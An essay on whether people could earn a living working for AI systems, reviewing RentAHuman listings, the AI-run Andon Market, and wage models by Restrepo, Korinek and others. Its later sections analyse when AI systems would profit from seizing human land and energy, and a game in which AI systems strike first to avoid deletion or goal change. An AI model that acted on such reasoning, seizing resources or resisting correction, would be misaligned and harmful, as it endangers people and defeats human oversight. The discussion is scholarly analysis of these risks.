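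It is also hard to tell how many of the customers were AI agents. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 99 listings came through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, and all 99 were labelled "human". YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks at the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 72 carried an agent or bot label and 676 a human one, but the labels don't show who designed or controlled a task. Of the tasks with an agent or bot label, 75.0% called for action in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of the human-labelled tasks. That fits the idea that AI systems would buy manual work first. But the 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names, and over 40% of the tasks were research fieldwork, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as unconfirmed.

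The listings give some idea of what checking involves. Of the 779 tasks, 37.1% included a request for a photo, 30.9% for proof of the worker's identity, and 19.4% for work, availability or evidence on several occasions. Some of these requests may have been part of the job itself. When they were meant to prove that the job was done, the worker did part of the work of checking.

News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000 and a credit card and told it to open the shop and turn a profit. Luna held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. It hired two full-time workers for physical tasks it can't do itself (Fortune, 2026). They greet customers and restock the shelves.

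Luna was bad at checking on its employees. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in around $20,000, and the AI models that ran it had cost about the same.

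Neither RentAHuman nor Andon Market is a clear case of an AI system hiring people for its own goals. According to JURIST, an agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or a developer. Andon Labs owns Andon Market, signed the lease, chose the goal of profit, and formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing the company. The shop isn't yet profitable, so for now its workers depend on how much its owners value the experiment.

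## What human work would earn, and whether anyone could live on it

AI systems will pay a person no more than a machine would cost for the same job, so her wage depends on what makes machines expensive. If the systems are short only of compute, her work is worth whatever they can do with the compute it saves. If they are also short of land or energy, they compete with her for resources she needs to live. Economists have modelled both situations and found very different wages.

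### When compute is the scarce input

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every job, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. For physical work, he counts energy as part of compute.

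The amount of any kind of work done is X = L + Q/α, where L is the human labour and Q the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. If it takes 50 units of compute to match a plumber, two plumbers and 100 units of compute do the work of four plumbers. Total output depends on the amounts of every kind of work and has constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

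*Bottleneck work* is work that growth depends on. Unless the economy keeps doing more of it, either output stops growing or the value of an extra hour of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He suggests crafts, hospitality and the work of judges as examples, and suspects academic economics is another.

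Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If only people did some bottleneck job, the number of people would limit how much of it got done, and the rest of the economy would grow until that job held everything up. It would then be worth putting compute into it. This is compatible with Ricardo's theory of trade. England and Portugal both specialise in his example, but Restrepo points out that the theory never required both sides to do so. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods and its costs set the price.

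From then on, each extra unit of compute adds the same amount to output, however much there already is. Say it adds 3 dollars a day. A plumber who comes to work frees 50 units for other uses, so she adds 150 dollars a day, and competition among employers makes that her wage. With ten plumbers and 1,000 units of compute, output is 3 × (1,000 + 500), or 4,500 dollars a day. The table shows what happens as compute grows (the figures are invented).

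| Units of compute | Output per day, in dollars | Wages of all ten plumbers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 31,500 | 1,500 | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 301,500 | 1,500 | 0.5% |

The labour share heads for zero, although no plumber has taken a pay cut. Nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute.

Some people may keep supplementary jobs that no machine does, but these pay less than the value of the compute needed to automate them. If a machine needs 80 units of compute, worth 240 dollars, to replace a portrait painter for a day, she can't charge 250. Restrepo's explanation is that people keep these jobs because so many are available to do them that wages are too low for automation to be worthwhile. He doesn't exempt jobs that depend on a human touch. He thinks enough compute could make up for its absence, and he doubts that anyone would keep a sick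 child from a far better artificial doctor because it lacked that touch.

### What a brain's worth of compute would pay

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, though he later starts the range at 10¹⁵. Suppose, for illustration, that 10¹⁵ operations per second rent for 2 dollars an hour. If an AI needed that much compute to do a worker's job, she could earn at most 2 dollars an hour, or 16 dollars in an eight-hour day. The limit would be 20 dollars an hour if the job took 10¹⁶, and 2,000 dollars an hour if it took 10¹⁸. With estimates this far apart, we can't tell whether she would be destitute or rich.

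The amount of computing a worker's brain does is also a poor guide to her wage, which depends on how much compute a machine needs for the same job. That may be far less than her brain uses. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels easy to a person but takes a machine a lot of compute. A worker who can do both should therefore earn more by carrying parcels up a mountain than by doing arithmetic.

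In Restrepo's model, the price of compute falls and eventually settles at what an extra unit adds to output, which is 3 dollars in the plumbers' economy, and wages settle with it.

Machines still have less total compute than people. Restrepo puts the economy's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second, based on a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ each would have 8,000 times as much. But he also cites an estimate that the economy's capacity could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run, which would make all human brains together negligible even at 10¹⁸ each.

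### When average wages go up

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before there was any compute. If 1% of workers, a representative mix of all trades, moved to an island and worked exactly as people did in the old economy, they would produce 1% of the old output, assuming constant returns to scale. The move can't raise total output, because a competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible. So these workers must have been adding at least 1% of the old output before they moved, and since wages equal what workers add, they were earning at least that much.

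This result concerns the total, so an individual plumber can still lose. It also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the islanders need land or fuel that the AI economy also uses, they may not be able to get it, and Restrepo says the argument then fails. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He argues that wages and land rents together would rise even without that expansion, but he takes for granted that people own the land.

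In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving to full automation could still lower wages. In the past, wages fell when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The owners of AI might also gain so much political power that workers no longer receive what they add to output. And growth may need things that neither labour nor compute can replace, such as rare earth minerals.

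The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin criticize the island argument more directly in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about the paper. Fradkin calls the argument ridiculous. They compare it to the idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, but a powerful AI might use up the wood first. Benzell adds that investors might stop buying tools for people once robots offered better returns, and a carpenter earns less without a saw.

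Neither expects wages to fall, though. Benzell gave a 70% chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI, and Fradkin gave 80%. Benzell thinks the labour share could drop from about 60% to between 5% and 20%, but he gives less than a 10% chance that it would be under 1% by then. His example of a job that would survive comes from a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly families. Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual priest in that role, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether it counted.

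### How soon wages could fall

The path to full automation depends on whether compute or software limits it. If compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that machines take over a job gradually, as it becomes worth the compute, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, a new program can take over a job suddenly. For example, a translator might earn 300 dollars a day because no machine can handle legal contracts. Once a program can do the same work for 20 dollars of compute a day, her daily wage drops to 20 dollars, unless she can do something else that machines can't.

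Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can make up for some of this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

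Korinek and Suh calculate how much automation wages can withstand. In their model, production requires a large number of different tasks. Capital, such as machines and computers, can do the automated ones, and people can do any of them. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that capital can do. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Beyond it, the remaining tasks can't occupy everyone, so some people work alongside machines and labour earns only what capital earns.

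Wages can fall steeply well before the threshold. In one illustration with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until capital can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Workers in such an economy would have good reason to think automation was helping them until shortly before the drop. More capital pushes the threshold back.

Korinek and Suh then add an input that nobody can increase, such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of total income. In their scenario, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, so some are always left to people. Wages rise for ever without the fixed input, but with it they peak after about ten years, and after about 25 labour is no longer scarcer than capital. Investors add machines until one more would earn only enough to cover its wear and the return that savers demand, and wages fall to what that machine would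 earn.

With the values used in the main simulations, a worker earns about 1.4 units of output at first and 0.5 after full automation. If there is also a fixed input, the wage falls to 0.14, the sum of a 10% depreciation rate and a 4% return to savers.

### People and machines on the same land

Korinek's earlier model, in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), focuses on this kind of scarcity. Output is Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T), where L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and T is a fixed factor such as land or energy. People and machines divide all output between them, and either population grows if it gets more than its upkeep and shrinks if it gets less. Using US figures for 2018, Korinek counts 68% of GDP as absorbed by humans through consumption and 18% by machines through investment. He thinks the second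 figure is far too low because firms record much of their spending on machines as ordinary running costs.

The *absorption frontier* is the set of combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain indefinitely. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek 2018) includes a simple model in which people and machines do the same work at different speeds. Suppose half of all income goes to landowners, so that with L_h people, L_m machines and one unit of land, output is the square root of A_h L_h + A_m L_m. Let a person's productivity, A_h, be 90 and a machine's, A_m, be 900, and let each need one unit of output for upkeep. These invented numbers give three notable points on the frontier.

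| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| As many people as possible | 250 | 200 | 450 |
| No people | 0 | 900 | 900 |

Adding 200 machines lets the same land support 250 people instead of 90, because the machines are so productive. If they were less than twice as productive as people, they would use more than they added to the human share, and people would do best without any.

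The 250 people live mostly on the rent from the land, however. Each earns a tenth of a unit by working, so their wages total 25 units, and the rent provides the other 225 they need. The machines earn only their own upkeep, and Korinek calls them "emancipated but broke".

If the machines owned the land instead, the people would have a tenth of what they need, and their numbers would shrink until only machines were left. Korinek argues that such an economy could function well. It would still have customers, because machines would buy each other's output.

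He calls the struggle over the fixed factor a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until they run out of food. As machines become more productive, they multiply and bid up the price of land. The number of people and the value of their work then fall towards zero. He calls this result the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population".

He allows for three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the property and leave machines only their upkeep, if AI systems have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human food and other necessities, or if AI systems need something that only human labour can provide. The space settlers would meet the second condition if they wanted only asteroids, and the third if no robot could repair their fuel valves. Korinek sees a similar danger from rich people who enhance their minds and bodies. According to the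 Darden School of Business summary, the enhanced people would in effect compete with everyone else as a separate species.

### The condition for living on a wage

When machines multiply until each earns only its upkeep, it is easy to work out what a person could earn. Call a machine's daily upkeep c_m, and suppose it can do A_mj units of task j in a day. It has to earn c_m from them, so each unit sells for c_m/A_mj. A person who does A_hj units a day can't charge more than the machine does, and earns A_hj × c_m/A_mj. She chooses the task where this is highest. Her wage covers her own upkeep, c_h, only if in her best task

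A_hj/A_mj ≥ c_h/c_m.

A worker who costs as much to keep as a machine has to be at least as productive as the machine in some task. If she costs half as much, she has to be at least half as productive.

Take a welder who also knows how to inspect pipes. A machine's upkeep is 30 dollars a day, and so is hers.

| | Welding | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's output per day | 60 | 200 |
| Welder's output per day | 6 | 4 |
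| Price per unit, in dollars | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Welder's earnings per day, in dollars | 3.00 | 0.60 |

The worker's comparative advantage is in welding, where she is a tenth as productive as the machine, compared with a fiftieth in the other job. Welding earns her 3 dollars instead of 60 cents, but she needs 30 dollars to live on. Knowing her comparative advantage helps her choose the best-paid job but doesn't raise what that job pays.

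Her pay would be low even at the best price she could hope for, which was four hamburgers per video in the example of hamburgers and cat videos. She would get that price if many AI systems made both goods and competed with one another. An AI system makes four hamburgers with 20 joules, and she uses 10,000 joules to make the video. If she has to buy her energy with what she earns, she can replace only a five-hundredth of what she used.

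People may need less upkeep than machines. A machine that draws one kilowatt around the clock uses about eight times as much energy as a person's food contains. If upkeep meant only this energy, a person could survive by being about an eighth as productive as the machine. But growing that food takes much more energy than it contains, and people also need homes, clothes, clean water and about two decades of upbringing. Engineers can also redesign the machine to use less energy, while a person will still need about as much food.

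Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that two centuries of rising wages under automation may be a poor guide to wages under AGI, because no earlier machine could replace workers in every task. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but they expect most people to become much better off because of income from other sources, such as investments.

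### The assumption that divides Restrepo from Korinek

Restrepo and Korinek disagree because only Korinek's model includes a fixed input, land. In Restrepo's model, the millionth unit of compute adds as much output as the first, so compute keeps its price, and so does human work that saves compute. In Korinek's model, each new machine adds less output than the one before because there is less land per machine. Eventually a new machine adds only enough to cover its upkeep, and the price of human work falls along with the price of machine work. Korinek and Suh get both outcomes from the same model by leaving out or including the fixed input.

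The economy with 250 people also shows why Restrepo can accept that land is scarce and still expect people to be richer. Without machines, 90 people earn 45 units in wages and 45 in rent. With 200 machines, total wages fall to 25, even though there are almost three times as many workers, while rent rises to 225. Total human income rises from 90 to 250. Restrepo's conclusion holds if people own the land. A person who owns nothing loses four-fifths of her income, because the wage falls from half a unit to a tenth.

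Korinek's assumption seems safer than Restrepo's for judging whether people could live by working for AI systems with their own goals. Restrepo assumes that the supply of everything except human skill can grow without limit. That might be roughly true for a while, if engineers keep finding ways to use less land and energy for each computation, but it is hard to believe that it could stay true forever on a single planet.

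### Horses, fields and power stations

Something similar happened to horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from roughly 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. Korinek uses horses as an example in his 2019 slides and quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that people would lose their place in production as horses did when tractors arrived.

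Suppose a horse ploughs 2 acres a day and eats a dollar's worth of feed, while a tractor ploughs 20 acres a day and costs 5 dollars a day to own and run. (These figures are invented.) Once there are plenty of tractors, the price of ploughing falls to 25 cents an acre, so the horse earns 50 cents a day, which is 50 cents less than its feed costs. It costs a fifth as much to keep as the tractor but does only a tenth of the work. A farmer might accept the loss to keep an old favourite, but he wouldn't breed more horses for ploughing.

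The fall in horse numbers is what we would expect from the survival condition, and it shows that a useful worker can stop being worth feeding. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to people, because a horse owned nothing and had no say in how the fields that grew its oats were used. Its owner decided whether it ate and had foals. Most of the remaining horses are kept for riding and racing, which people enjoy for their own sake.

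Steve Newman makes the corresponding argument about people and energy in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's optimistic essay about jobs. He argues that economics guarantees people work only if AI systems couldn't make better use of anything people need, such as energy, living space and the inputs for growing food. Otherwise, AI systems would outbid people for those things, and only politics could stop it. Newman hopes governments would step in, as Smith expects, but says that relying on them to do so is a very different argument from comparative advantage.

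Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people, and a company that builds solar panels for data centres offers 10,000 dollars a year to rent it. To match that offer, the five would each have to pay 2,000 dollars a year, on top of expenses such as seed and roof repairs. If they each earned 3 dollars a day, like the welder, they would make about 1,100 dollars a year. The company could outbid them and cover the field with solar panels without wishing them any harm.

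Newman adds that many jobs involve trusting the worker with something valuable. If AI drives more safely, a delivery firm won't trust a person with a van and its load, however little she charges, because the van costs more than her wage. Few patients would choose a human surgeon to save money if an artificial one had a better success rate. Such workers might not find work even if they offered to do it for free.

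One reader gave Smith's answer, that AI systems would be too busy with more valuable work, such as fusion power. That holds only while there are too few AI systems to do the less valuable work as well.

### Could people do better than horses?

People can do thousands of jobs, and only the best one matters for the survival condition. A horse that loses to the tractor at ploughing has few other options, but a welder might be half as good as a machine at calming frightened patients or judging a dog show. In some jobs, a machine may not count as a replacement at all. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since spectators care about human effort and achievement. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society could reserve for people even if machines could do them. They find that with enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing after full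 automation became possible.

All this would help people less because they would also be competing with one another. If everyone turned to the same few jobs, the price of that work would fall well below what a machine would charge, as it does for Restrepo's supplementary work. Athletes, priests and judges also serve mostly other people, who would need income from land, energy or some other source to pay them.

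Another reply is that governments can reserve some land and energy for people, through the reserved property rights on Korinek's list or through a legal minimum of energy and compute for human use, as one of Newman's readers proposed. If that covered food and housing, a wage of 3 dollars a day would be enough for small comforts. But people would then survive on what the law set aside for them rather than on their wages, and would depend on someone being able to enforce that law against AI systems that had a better use for the land and energy.

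Machines may also remain scarce for a long time. The survival condition assumes that machines are so plentiful that each earns only its upkeep. If factories can't build welding machines fast enough, a machine that costs 30 dollars a day to keep might rent for 300. A weld would then sell for 5 dollars instead of 50 cents, and the welder would earn 30 dollars a day, exactly what she needs. Smith expects a shortage of chips to limit AI before a shortage of energy does. The slowdown in chip improvement that Thompson and colleagues describe makes this more plausible.

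But a high rent is also a reason to build more machines. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chipmaking equipment to be bottlenecks in the short run, but factories can make more of these, unlike land or minerals. They think compute could earn very high returns, possibly for a long time, and then no more than any other capital. The welder's 30 dollars would last only until factories had made enough machines to bring the rent down.

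## When taking pays better than trading

Every wage in the previous section depends on the buyer having to pay. AI systems strong enough to take a person's land, energy or labour will keep paying for it only if trading makes the systems better off than taking would.

### What Ricardo's traders own

Ricardo's argument assumes that each country controls its own workers and fields, so it can refuse a trade and live on what it makes. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on an online forum, removes that control by imagining a mirror universe with an evil double of Ricardo. There, the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone to produce what he wants. He would still do best to have the Portuguese make wine and the English make cloth, so comparative advantage still determines which job each country gets, but no longer who drinks the wine. The Portuguese can't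 refuse his orders and go back to living on what they make, because he can kill them.

Horses never chose to work for their owners and couldn't leave, so the post's author thinks Ricardo's theory never applied to them. An AI system that can force people to work, or take what they have, doesn't need to compensate them, so the author doesn't think being able to trade with it makes people safe. The author reread the post a year later and still endorsed it.

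A conqueror also has to decide whether to feed the people it conquers. The welder in the previous section did 3 dollars' worth of work a day and needed 30 dollars of upkeep. An AI system that owned her would lose 27 dollars a day by keeping her alive, and it might also gain from using the land under her house for something else.

Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar point about colonial America in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He argues that comparative advantage gave Europeans no selfish reason to leave Native Americans their land, because people's labour need not be worth more than the land they live on. The post about horses corrects him slightly. Ricardo's model does imply that Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully, but they might have gained more by taking the land.

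### The trade-or-take inequality

Let V be what the seized resources are worth to the taker, C the cost of the conflict, and G the value today of all the future gains from trade that the taker gives up. Taking pays when

V − C > G.

The blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives nearly the same rule in words. At first glance, a creature able to take someone's property would do so if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the owner would produce with it.

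Suppose the space settlers want the land under a town for a solar field. In this invented example, the land is worth $100 million to them, and fighting the town for it would cost $80 million. Trading with the townspeople saves the settlers $2 million a year. If they discount future income at 5% a year, trade that lasts forever is worth $40 million today.

| In millions of dollars | V | C | V − C | G | What pays better |
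|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town can defend itself | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 | Trading, by 20 |
| The settlers get better weapons | 100 | 30 | 70 | 40 | Taking, by 30 |
| Robots replace most of the town's workers | 100 | 80 | 20 | 8 | Taking, by 12 |

The town is as strong in the last row as in the first, but its people are in danger because the settlers now save only 400,000 dollars a year by trading with them. The danger can begin before the robots arrive. If the settlers expect to need the townspeople for only ten more years, the trade is worth about 15 million dollars today, and taking the land already pays better than trading.

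Besides paying for weapons, the settlers risk ruining part of the land, bringing in the town's allies, and losing the fight. If they own equipment worth 300 million dollars and have a one-in-ten chance of losing it all, that adds 30 million to the expected cost of fighting. An AI system that owns nothing doesn't have this reason to hold back.

The settlers could also offer to buy the land. If the town is strong and a war would cost 80 million dollars, they would rather pay 70 million for the land, so the town could sell at a good price and move. If a war would cost only 30 million, they would pay no more than that, even though the land is worth just as much to them. The sale might be legal, but the town's power to resist determines the highest price it can get.

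### Taking the energy for a cat video

The comparison was even worse for the person who sold cat videos for hamburgers. Trading with her saved the AI system 50 joules a day, but taking her energy would give it 100,000 joules a day, 2,000 times as much. If overcoming her resistance took 10 million joules, the system would recover them in about 100 days.

A more efficient AI system has more reason to take the energy. Suppose it becomes a thousand times better at making both goods. Each purchase still saves enough to make half a video, but the system could now make 500,000 videos, instead of 500, with the energy she uses for one. She would be safest if the system had no use for more energy, perhaps because it was short only of chips.

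### Settlers and Native Americans

European colonists in North America traded with Native Americans for a long time and also took most of their land. Native hunters supplied beaver pelts and deerskins. Shell beads called wampum were legal currency in Massachusetts for a time. Colonists also bought large tracts of land from tribes, though often on terms they imposed or misrepresented.

Fur traders needed Native hunters to stay alive and keep their forests, while farmers wanted to clear the forests and plough the land. As farming settlements spread, settlers came to value the land more than trade with the people living on it. Taking it by force also became less risky as settlers grew in number, disease and war reduced Native populations, and tribes lost the rival European empires that had once armed them and sought them as allies.

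Adapting to the newcomers' economy did little to protect the Cherokee. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive, a blogger who wants AI systems to be able to own property, describes President Jefferson's plan to persuade tribes to switch from hunting to more intensive farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Guive thinks the plan worked well for the Cherokee. President Jackson's government then broke its treaties with them and sent them to what is now Oklahoma, even though the US Supreme Court had held in 1832 that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land.

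Guive doubts that the removal was in Americans' own interest. He blames racist ideology and a government with too few police to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had less reason to believe American promises, which made later wars more costly. He may be right about the country as a whole, but the settlers who got the farms didn't pay for most of those wars. People who can leave others to bear the losses from a conflict will start one even when the total losses exceed the gains.

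Guive finds Tasmania a clearer case where taking was more profitable than trading. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and British colonists found no authorities there to negotiate with. They killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a penal colony. By contrast, Britain let some of India's royal houses keep their lands until 1948. Guive concludes that people would be in most danger if a separate and far stronger society of AI systems appeared suddenly. He expects them to be safer if many kinds of AI systems gradually join organisations that also include people.

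These histories show that years of trade don't guarantee safety. But we can't infer from them how AI systems would choose, because the settlers were humans who needed the same farmland as the people they displaced. AI systems might want less of what people need, or much more.

### Why strong AI systems might respect property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should care less about what AI systems want and more about whether people and AI systems share the same law. *Prefer law to values* (Hanson, 2009) compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell. She looks for people she likes, low prices and neighbours who leave her savings alone, and cares much less about her neighbours' opinions. If robots settle disputes with people under the same law that keeps the peace among robots, Hanson expects people's savings to buy them a comfortable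 life, even once the robots are far more capable than they are.

Hanson accepts that neighbours' tastes matter when the neighbours crowd something you enjoy, such as a hiking trail, but he expects this to be a small problem compared with keeping the peace. With the space settlers it could be a large problem, since they might want all the land and energy that people live on. One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are*, points out that people would in principle gain far more from AI systems that wanted them to be happy than from trading with systems that didn't. Hanson's case for law rests partly on his argument in *Chalmers Reply #2* that enforcing contracts would be much easier and safer than proving that AI systems, and all the systems they go on to build, will always have benign values.

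Shared law helps people only if the strong have a reason to keep it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests a reason that doesn't depend on kindness. Suppose there were a thousand AI systems of equal strength. Without law, any 600 of them could rob the other 400, and then 350 of the winners could rob the other 250. They can all avoid this by promising to side with whoever is attacked. A system that wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority in secret, and every system it approaches may report the plot to avoid punishment. Even if the plot succeeds, the winners are left in a smaller group that has just shown it will rob a minority. The same promise could also protect people who are weaker than the AI systems.

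Guive asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is worth roughly a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. They have enough votes to amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody anywhere would trust that their property was safe afterwards. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin partly reversed the policy within a few years.

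On this account, AI systems would have a reason not to rob people even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely on rent. After a robbery, other systems would fear that they might be next, and would stop working and investing. In the town example, suppose the settlers' trade with other AI systems is worth 10 billion dollars to them. If robbing the town frightened away 1% of that trade, the settlers would lose 100 million dollars, which is all the land is worth.

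This is the best argument that people could keep their property even if they had nothing useful to sell. It doesn't require AI systems to like people, and it gets stronger as the AI systems' own economy grows.

### Rules that leave people out

Guive's argument fails if AI systems can rob people without alarming one another. American settlers took Cherokee land while their courts went on enforcing deeds and contracts between settlers, and a farmer in Ohio had little reason to fear that he would be next. Guive describes damage to negotiations with other tribes. He doesn't show that settlers stopped trusting each other to respect property, which he would have to show to support his argument about AI systems.

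*Might law save us from uncaring AI* identifies the same weakness. If one obvious line separates people from AI systems, everyone can expect the robbing to stop at that line, and robbing people looks like a special case. The post therefore recommends applying the same laws to both groups. It also favours having many kinds of robots, including robot-human mixtures, and small ties such as trade and friendship, so that nobody is sure who would side with whom.

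Financial ties could also help protect people's property. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent to a merchant couldn't recover their money once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. AI systems might likewise object to the robbery of a person who owed them a great deal. But if people's share of the economy shrinks towards nothing, their debts shrink too, and lenders could recover what they were owed from whoever seized the property.

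Guive doesn't think a conflict would so readily divide AI systems from people. Most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war, and once there are many AI systems, they might form alliances that include people. He argues that denying AI systems rights would itself create that division, and notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

He accepts that his argument wouldn't apply to a single AI system stronger than everyone else combined, since it wouldn't need to worry about alarming others. In early 2026 he gave a 5–10% chance that AI systems improving their own software would cause a sudden leap that could produce such a system. His argument would also fail if AI systems could cooperate perfectly without property rules. He expects them to cooperate better than people do, but still to hide information and break promises. Showing one another their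 code might not help much, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AI systems built on them.

A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* makes the more basic objection that property is only a social and political convention. Hanson's and Guive's arguments are compatible with this, since they try to explain why AI systems would keep the convention. But AI systems could keep it among themselves and change who counts as an owner.

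### Salib and Goldstein's payoff table

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) formally models the choice between war and trade that people and AI systems face. It starts from current law, which treats an AI system as property. The owner may delete the system or change its goals, and courts and police would back the owner. A system with goals of its own therefore has a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to strike before it does. Each cell below gives the AI systems' payoff first, then people's.

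| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people leave them alone, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI systems do better by attacking either way, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The result depends only on how each side ranks the outcomes, not on the particular numbers.

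Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. Suppose people still make the systems work for them but treat them less harshly. The systems will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. People will prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone only if they keep more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, the systems could get 1,500 and people 3,500. With only 3,999, no division would satisfy both. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they give something up every day they honor it.

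A treaty against war would fail as well, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, though. An AI system could design a vaccine in return for some compute, and if either side cheated, the other could sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and claim damages for harm. In their model, each completed bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

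| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Trading is now the best outcome for both sides, but it isn't the only stable one. An AI system that expects people to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual fear alone could start a war. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by giving both sides a shared expectation of peace.

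There is also evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but neither side in these cases was thousands of times more productive than the other.

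### When the promise stops binding

Only future bargains count toward the 1,667, because an AI system that attacks keeps what it gained from past bargains, even if it has made a million of them. If attacking becomes worth 50,000 to the system, because it has grown stronger or people own more, it must expect 16,667 future bargains for trading to pay better.

The model also leaves out discounting, the lower value traders put on later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more bargains were necessary. But with enough discounting, no number of bargains makes trading pay better than attacking. Suppose that after each bargain there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that trade ends permanently, perhaps because a machine has replaced the person. The two sides can then expect a thousand bargains, worth a total of 3,000 to each, and attacking still pays better.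 The chance would have to be below 0.06% for trading to pay better.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge several limits to their argument. It covers only AI systems of "moderate" power, which stand some chance of defeating people but also run a real risk of losing. A system that could reliably overpower everyone might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. The peace they describe also depends on human labour keeping some value. AI systems might trade with people for land or other resources, but that trade would end once people had sold what they had. Like Smith, Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems short of energy could gain by seizing the power supply and letting people starve.

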